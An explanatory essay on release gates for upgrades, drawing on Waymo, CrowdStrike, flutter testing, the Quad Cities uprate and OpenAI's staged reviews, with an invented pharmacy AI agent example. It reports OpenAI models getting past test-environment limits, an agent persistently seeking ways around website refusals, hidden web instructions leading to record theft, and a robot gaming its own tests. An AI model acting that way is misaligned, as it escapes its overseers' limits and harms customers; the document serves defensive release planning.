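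dpa-AFX's *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities, but only rides that meet a closed lane provide evidence about how the cars handle one. To judge a correction, Waymo would need to know how many closures its cars met and what share they handled correctly. If its cars had failed at 1 closure in 50, the corrected cars would need to handle about 150 in a row without an error to show that their failure rate was probably lower.

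Waymo's control over its fleet did let it respond quickly. In April, it added restrictions the same day an empty car drove into a flooded road in Texas, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

### Learning from the public

Sheehy and Reed argue that no test can fully represent the real world, so some faults will always appear only after release. Google goes further and claims that "faster is safer", because small, frequent releases each contain few possible causes of trouble, and engineers can find and reverse a bad change quickly. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test written a year earlier would have barely covered this use.

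The objection to a staged release is that the firm learns by putting other people at risk. In the pharmacy's canary, about 10 extra customers got dangerous answers so that the chain could learn that version 5 was worse. None of them had agreed to take part, whereas patients in a drug trial give their consent, and many large trials have an independent committee that can recommend stopping early. A driverless car also puts people at risk who are not customers, such as a worker in a closed lane.

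Asking for volunteers answers part of this objection. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose to be early adopters, and Sheehy and Reed suggest a canary group whose members know they are in one. But volunteers are less typical than a random sample, so a release to them provides weaker evidence about everyone else. A firm also can't ask everyone its system might affect, such as every pedestrian in a city.

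Delay can also hurt people. Suppose version 5 halves the rate of dangerous answers instead of doubling it. If the chain keeps 99% of its customers on version 4 for 100 days while it checks version 5, about 500 of them will get dangerous answers that version 5 would have prevented. The chain does not know beforehand whether the new version is safer or more dangerous. It has better reason to release slowly after a capability step, when the possible harm is new and perhaps severe, than after a correction to a known fault.

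Google's claim that small, frequent releases are safer also depends on each change being small, problems showing up quickly and the firm being able to undo the damage. A search engine usually meets these conditions, but a car in traffic and an AI model with permission to order drugs do not meet the last one. Several small changes can also add up to a large one, as happened with GPT-4o.

The cases support the objection, because the public did not have to discover these faults. CrowdStrike could have found its fault by loading the final file on one of its Windows machines. Some of OpenAI's testers already doubted the model, and the company could have written a test for a risk that its staff had discussed. Waymo could have tried its cars at closed ramps on a private track, though real roadworks vary more than any track. Gradual release works better than testing for finding problems that nobody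 could have listed beforehand, such as the growth of personal advice on ChatGPT. Sheehy and Reed advise engineers to state what they expect to learn at each stage that earlier stages could not show them. If the engineers have no answer, that stage exposes users to a risk that testing could have spared them.

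## What to check before each step

Engineers can combine the methods described so far in a release gate, a stated set of checks that must pass before the next step. They can use the same gate for a capability step, such as giving an AI model a new tool, and for an exposure step, such as opening the model to more customers. As with a canary release, the team should write down in advance which results would stop the upgrade.

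| Check | Purpose | Evidence that satisfies it | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly changed | Establish which version the evidence is about | Full comparison of old and new code, weights, settings, tools and permissions | A difference nobody can explain, or a change made after testing |
| Assumptions and hazards | Find old evidence that no longer applies | Change impact analysis and an updated hazard analysis | A broken assumption with nothing in its place |
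| Old behaviour | Find regressions | Paired comparison with the last version and with a fixed earlier baseline | A loss above the agreed limit in any critical group of cases |
| New abilities | Find harms that the old tests could not show | Tests with strong elicitation, as long as the longest permitted run | A dangerous ability that no safeguard covers, or tests too easy or too short to tell |
| Safeguards | Confirm that protection has kept up with ability | Attempts to defeat the safeguards using the new version | A safeguard that worked only against the old version |
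| Next exposure | Make sure the stage is worth its risk | Written list of what the stage can show, with the uses and waiting time it needs | Nothing new to learn, or a possible harm too severe to learn from in public |
| Rollback and monitoring | Limit the harm from anything the other checks missed | Timed drill on the real system | People notice or stop a fault too slowly to prevent serious harm |
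| Who may say no | Keep the release date from deciding the result | Signed approval from someone who is not responsible for the date | A refusal or a missing signature |

Any repair creates a new version, so after a failure the team returns to the first check. It can skip only tests whose results the repair cannot affect.

### Predicting the next speed in flight tests

Test pilots face a similar decision whenever they fly a new or altered aircraft faster than before. The danger is flutter, in which airflow amplifies the vibrations of a wing or tail and may break it. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, writes that in the early years pilots flew to top speed to see whether the aircraft stayed stable. In 1935 the German engineer Von Schlippe began shaking aircraft in flight at gradually higher speeds and measuring the response. A Junkers JU90 still fluttered and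 crashed in 1938, probably because the equipment for shaking it and recording its movement was inadequate.

Engineers now measure damping, which describes how quickly a vibration dies away. It reaches zero at the flutter speed. They expand the operating envelope in four steps:

1. Predict the flutter speed from calculations, wind-tunnel models and vibration tests on the ground.
2. Fly at a steady speed well below it, shake the structure and measure the damping.
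3. Extend the trend to predict the damping at the next speed.
4. Fly at that speed only if the measurements so far agree with the predictions and the predicted damping is still safe.

Suppose the damping is 0.08 at 300 knots and 0.07 at 320 knots. The engineers expect 0.06 at 340 knots but measure 0.04. The aircraft is in no immediate danger, but damping fell by 0.03 instead of 0.01, and another fall of that size would leave only 0.01 at 360 knots. The engineers should stop and find out why the prediction was wrong. If they had checked only whether the aircraft was stable at 340 knots, they would have continued.

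This method gave enough warning on a KC-135 tanker fitted with winglets, the small upright surfaces at the wing tips. Damping fell gradually as two vibrations began to reinforce each other, and the team ended the test before it became unsafe. For an F-16 fighter with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the damping figures closely predicted the speed at which oscillation began.

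Kehoe doubts that the method would give enough warning of a sudden change, because an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. The acceleration between two test points is the most hazardous moment. When he wrote, engineers had no damping figures during the acceleration and relied on experience as they watched the sensor readings. Smaller speed steps reduce this risk but make testing take longer. The basic F-14 fighter needed 489 shaking runs to clear its operating envelope, and the Gulfstream III business jet needed 177.

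Weak tests can also miss the limit. In the 1950s, one team shook an aircraft's tail with sharp rudder movements and saw no flutter. When the team used small rockets instead, the tail fluttered at a speed 5 knots lower, so the aircraft had already flown faster than its flutter speed without anyone knowing. Similarly, weak elicitation can fail to bring out an ability that an AI model has.

Later tools improve the prediction. NASA's flutterometer, described in Tech Briefs, calculates at each test point how far the next step can safely go, supplementing the "traditional, but unreliable" damping trends. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report that NASA has also flown an experimental aircraft, the X-56A, beyond its flutter speed by using active control to keep it stable. Beyond that speed, the aircraft's safety depends on the controller, so a change to the controller's software needs as much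 checking as a change to the wing.

### Quad Cities and the limits of a short hold

Nuclear operators also work in steps when they increase a reactor's output, which is called a power uprate. At each hold point, they compare measurements with predictions before they continue. Quad Cities, a plant with two reactors in Illinois, shows why the length of the hold matters.

In March 2002 the operator, Exelon, finished refuelling Unit 2 and then raised its permitted thermal power by 17.8%, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts. Exelon had analysed the change with a general method that the NRC had already approved, and three other plants had set precedents for using it. In June a cover plate broke off the steam dryer, a metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam, and pieces of the dryer travelled down the main steam line. NRC (2004) describes this failure and the next two:

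| Date | Reactor | Warning signs | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Unit 2 | Wetter steam; small disturbances in pressure, water level and steam flow | Cover plate broke off |
| May–June 2003 | Unit 2 | Wetter steam only | Cracks about 2.3 metres long, broken braces |
| October–November 2003 | Unit 1 | Wetter steam; changes in steam flow and pressure | Piece of about 17 by 23 cm missing; damaged relief valve and pipe supports |

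Engineers inspecting Unit 2 again in March 2004 found new cracks after about eight months at the higher power, according to the NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2*.

Results from a lower flow do not reveal a resonance that starts only when the flow reaches a certain speed. Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010) explains that the faster steam flow caused an unexpected acoustic resonance, much as a bottle sounds a loud note when the air blown across it reaches the right speed. A simple estimate of the force on the dryer would not include this effect. Steam flow rises in proportion to power, and the force on an obstacle rises roughly with the square of the flow, so the estimate for a 17.8% power increase would be about 39% more force (1.178² ≈ 1.39).

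The damage was metal fatigue, which builds up over many cycles of vibration. At 20 cycles a second, for example, a day-long hold would put the dryer through about 1.7 million cycles, so a part that breaks after 100 million would survive any hold shorter than about 58 days.

After the first failure, Exelon fitted thicker cover plates and monitored moisture, pressure, steam flow and water level more closely. The next failure was in other parts of the dryer, so strengthening the broken part had not removed the cause. The monitoring revealed the problem slowly. NRC (2003) reports that staff noticed wetter steam on 6 May, reduced power after the moisture passed 0.35% later that month, and began shutting the reactor down on 10 June. Returning to the old power level did not bring the moisture back to normal, because the dryer was already cracked. Exelon was measuring a consequence of the damage,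 and measuring vibration directly could have given an earlier warning.

The NRC says the main safety components were reviewed in detail before uprates, while other parts received less attention. The dryer has no safety function, but a loose piece of it can hit parts that do. At Unit 1, marks on a pump suggested that the missing piece had passed through it. The NRC considered it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. Its notice asked operators to watch for unexpected effects of uprates but imposed no new requirements. General Electric, which designed the reactor, recommended monitoring and inspections.

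The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), a campaigning group, called the power uprate an "Experiment" on a question the industry could not answer in advance. Exelon's explanation partly supports this, since it named the industry's lack of experience with dryer failures from vibration as the root cause. John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute told Nuclear Engineering International that uprates do not cause every dryer problem, and some dryers had cracked early in the lives of other plants. But both Quad Cities reactors suffered damage within two years of the uprate, and Exelon eventually replaced both dryers.

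### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI described its staged process in November 2026. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before the model is released outside the company. It strengthened its safeguards after several incidents in which its models got past the limits of their test environments.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
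|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Containment, with automatic stops |
| Internal use | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, if staff allow it | Tests of alignment, blocking of forbidden actions, live monitoring |
| External release | Whatever customers connect it to | Protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale |

The move to internal use is both a capability step and an exposure step, because the model gains internet access and new users. It also removes the closed environment, which was the main protection during the research stage. A clean record in that environment is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave on the company's network, so the review before internal use needs its own tests. A pilot can test damping at 340 knots before trying 360, but OpenAI has no comparable single number that could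 show a model is ready for the internet.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI says its safety measures slow its releases. These measures include a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The automatic stop is important because people take much longer to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after monitoring found worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they had to pause the activity. So up to an hour could pass before anyone used a control that takes 35 seconds.

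Under the framework that OpenAI published in 2025, reviewers receive one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Separating them makes it harder for a strong result in one to hide a weakness in the other. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends whether to release the model. According to OpenAI, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

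People disagree about whether anyone in this arrangement can stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the board committee "supposedly" has a right of approval that includes halting a release. In safety decisions, the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. The four outside assessors could supply an independent view. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they receive access to models, data and staff, and that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors also have the right to publish, but their reports can stop a release only if someone with authority acts on them.

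### An invented upgrade at the gate

In this invented example, a pharmacy chain's AI agent orders stock from three approved suppliers. It works for half an hour at a time, and a buyer reads each order before it goes out. The agent can also read customers' records, which it uses to forecast demand. The chain wants version 6 to search the internet for cheaper stock and to work for eight hours overnight in all 50 branches.

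Before each step, the team lists exactly what changed. They know about the web browser and the longer runs, but comparing the old and new configurations also shows new standing instructions and a file where the agent keeps notes from one night to the next. Nobody had mentioned the file, and it stays on the list because a mistaken note could affect every later order.

**Assumptions and hazards.** Version 5 read only text from the chain and its suppliers, and it could send out only orders. With internet access, the agent could read a web page where a stranger has hidden instructions, and it could send customers' records to that stranger. No buyer reads the orders at night. The team adds three hazards to the analysis: theft of records, orders from fake suppliers, and a long series of small wrong orders.

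**Old behaviour.** The team runs both versions on the same 1,000 past orders. Version 6 makes 12 new mistakes, none on the most dangerous drugs, and corrects 14 old ones. The team also runs the first approved version on these orders and finds no gradual loss of performance since then, so this check passes.

**New abilities.** The team borrows the method of flight testing and lengthens the runs in steps, in a copy of the chain's network. In each step it makes 100 runs and counts how often the agent attempts a forbidden action. If attempts grow in proportion to time, the count should double when the length doubles:

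| Length of run | Predicted attempts in 100 runs | Measured attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | No prediction yet | 5 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 11 |
| 2 hours | 22 | 20 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 110 |

The records from the four-hour test show that when a supplier's website refuses a request, the agent spends its later hours looking for another way in. The permissions blocked every attempt, but the team still stops the upgrade. OpenAI found similar persistence when employees used its long-running model. If the team had jumped straight to eight hours, it would have had more trouble seeing when the behaviour began.

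**Safeguards.** A filter meant to keep customers' records inside the network stops 45 of 50 attempts to send them out. If the agent reads a page with hidden instructions in 1 run out of 10, 50 branches would have five such runs a night and about one theft every two nights. Ordering does not require customers' names, so instead of improving the filter, the team replaces the records with weekly sales totals, and the agent has nothing private to send. The team also limits the agent to 20 suppliers' websites, sets a nightly spending limit and makes the agent stop and report after two refusals.

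These repairs create version 6.1, which goes back to the first check. This time the attempts grow as predicted up to eight hours.

**Next exposure.** The chain plans to start with five branches for two weeks, which gives 70 runs. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect record would show only that fewer than about 4% of runs go wrong. The trial can reveal common problems, such as websites that the agent can't read, but it can't rule out rare ones, so the chain keeps the spending limit in place. Deliveries take three days, and the team waits for all of them before judging the orders.

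**Rollback and monitoring.** In a drill at 3 am, the team makes the agent place an absurd order. The alarm works, but the manager on call takes 25 minutes to stop the agent, which places 18 more orders in that time. The team then tries to roll back to version 5, which fails to start because it cannot read the new notes file. The team adds an automatic stop, changes version 5 to ignore the file and repeats the drill.

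The chain's head of medicines safety must approve the step and can refuse it. She does not report to the manager who wants the savings. Her approval covers version 6.1, the 20 websites, eight-hour runs and five branches. Any change beyond these must be checked and approved again.

### When releases come faster than checks

A gate like this takes time. Suppose a company produces a new version every four weeks and one team needs six weeks to check each of them in turn. Each version then adds two weeks of backlog:

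| Version | Ready in week | Checks start in week | Checks finish in week | Newest version by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 30 | 36 | 10 |
| 13 | 48 | 72 | 78 | 20 |

After a year, the company has produced 13 versions, which need 78 weeks of checking, and the team has done 52 of those weeks. If the company releases each version without waiting for its check, the result for version 13 arrives when customers may be using version 20. If it waits, version 13 goes out 30 weeks after it was ready.

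**Releasing less often**, with one release every six weeks to match the checks, may not stop the backlog from growing, because a release that contains six weeks of work may take longer to check than one that contains four. Suppose four of the team's six weeks go on tests that every release needs, whatever its size, and the other two on examining four weeks of changes. Checking a release then takes 4 + T/2 weeks, where T is the number of weeks between releases. At an interval of six weeks, checking takes seven, so the backlog still grows. The team keeps up only if T is at least eight, and it needs a slightly longer interval to recover from any delay.

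**Smaller changes** make the problem worse here. With a release every two weeks, each needs 4 + 1 = 5 weeks of checking. They help only if the company first cuts the work that every release needs. In general the shortest interval the team can sustain is twice that fixed work:

| Fixed checking work per release | Shortest sustainable interval |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
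| 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Half a day | 1 day |

A web company with automated tests can release every day, but a company that has to read the records of hundreds of eight-hour runs cannot.

**Parallel checks** by two teams would clear the queue, since together they could check a version every three weeks on average. But each result would arrive six weeks after the version was ready. By the time a team found a fault in version 1, developers would have built version 2 on top of it and finished half the work on version 3. Some tests also have a minimum length that extra staff can't shorten. If dryers crack after three months, a one-month test will miss the cracks no matter how many inspectors work on it.

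A pause in releases clears the backlog of checks only if it is long enough. In this example, the backlog after a year is 26 weeks of checking, and a two-week pause would offset the growth from only one release. Even after a pause long enough to clear it, the backlog would return unless the company had used the pause to speed up its checks or slow its releases.

OpenAI used its pauses partly for that purpose. In August it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. The new automated monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)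 reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks.

Competition discourages companies from pausing. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues for common standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals slowed down.

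### Small steps or full tests

Google favours frequent small releases, while the National Research Council would reserve full tests for major upgrades and use smaller tests between them. Each approach has a drawback that the other avoids.

Small tests tend to make a system look more reliable than it is. The National Research Council reports that weapons typically fail two to four times sooner in operational tests than in development tests. If a part runs for 400 hours between failures in a development test, its users might expect 100 to 200. A programme that relied on development tests through ten small upgrades could overestimate the system's reliability at every step. The council also found that programmes tend to test under mild conditions, because they can lose their funding after an early failure.

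Full tests are not enough on their own, because a company that runs them infrequently has to combine many changes in each one, which makes a failure hard to trace. At Quad Cities, a single step of 17.8% also gave engineers little chance to find the flow at which the resonance began. Smaller steps might have revealed it if the engineers had measured vibration directly or stayed at each level long enough.

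Small steps work best when engineers can gradually raise a quantity that predicts the danger, such as airspeed in flight testing or power in a reactor. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar approach for AI, with companies having to show adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed limit on capability. According to InfoCom, OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The company's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would not have reflected the pharmacy's upgrade either, because internet access and longer runs do not change how well a model predicts text.

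A sensible compromise is to use small steps for changes that engineers can measure on such a scale, and to run a full test whenever an assumption no longer holds, the system gains a new kind of tool or permission, or the changes since the last full test add up to more than an agreed amount. The last condition counts small changes together, as the FAA's rule for aircraft does. Someone other than the upgrade's developers should apply these conditions, since the developers save weeks of work by calling a change minor.

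The tests also have to change as systems improve, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, suggests running earlier versions on the new tests and keeping a fixed set of tasks that every version attempts. It also calls for an independent evaluator whose tasks the system cannot read, train on or modify. Otherwise a robot that helps choose its own upgrades could learn to satisfy the test without getting better at the work.

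### An emergency route for safety fixes

A strict gate also delays repairs. Suppose version 6.1 of the pharmacy's agent orders the wrong drug about once a day, and the developers have a correction. If they hold it six weeks for the full checks, the agent will make about 42 more wrong orders. If they release it after two days of checks, the agent will make about two more, but the hurried correction may contain a new fault. A 10% chance of a fault that causes five wrong orders a day for three days adds an expected 1.5 wrong orders (0.1 × 15). The faster route is clearly better, at about 3.5 wrong orders instead of 42.

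The answer changes if the correction could do much more damage. Suppose it had a 1% chance of spoiling a whole night's orders in all 50 branches, at 200 orders each. The expected cost would then be 100 wrong orders (0.01 × 10,000), more than the cost of waiting. Trying the correction in one branch first, a precaution that CrowdStrike did not take with its urgent updates, would reduce this to two. An emergency route therefore needs a few rules of its own:

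1. Restrict the system first if that removes the danger. The chain can switch off overnight ordering while it repairs the agent, as the operators at Quad Cities reduced power before they knew the full damage.
2. Put nothing in the release except the correction.
3. Always run the automated tests of old behaviour, reproduce the original fault to confirm that it has gone, and try the exact final files on a real machine.
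4. Start with a small group, and have the rollback ready.
5. Require the approval of a named person who is on duty at all hours and did not write the correction.
6. Complete the full gate within a fixed time, such as six weeks, or withdraw the correction and keep the restriction.

The team should also record every use of the emergency route and the reason for it. One use a year may mean the route works as intended. If developers use it every month, either the ordinary checks are missing too many faults or they are so slow that developers have begun to call ordinary upgrades emergencies.
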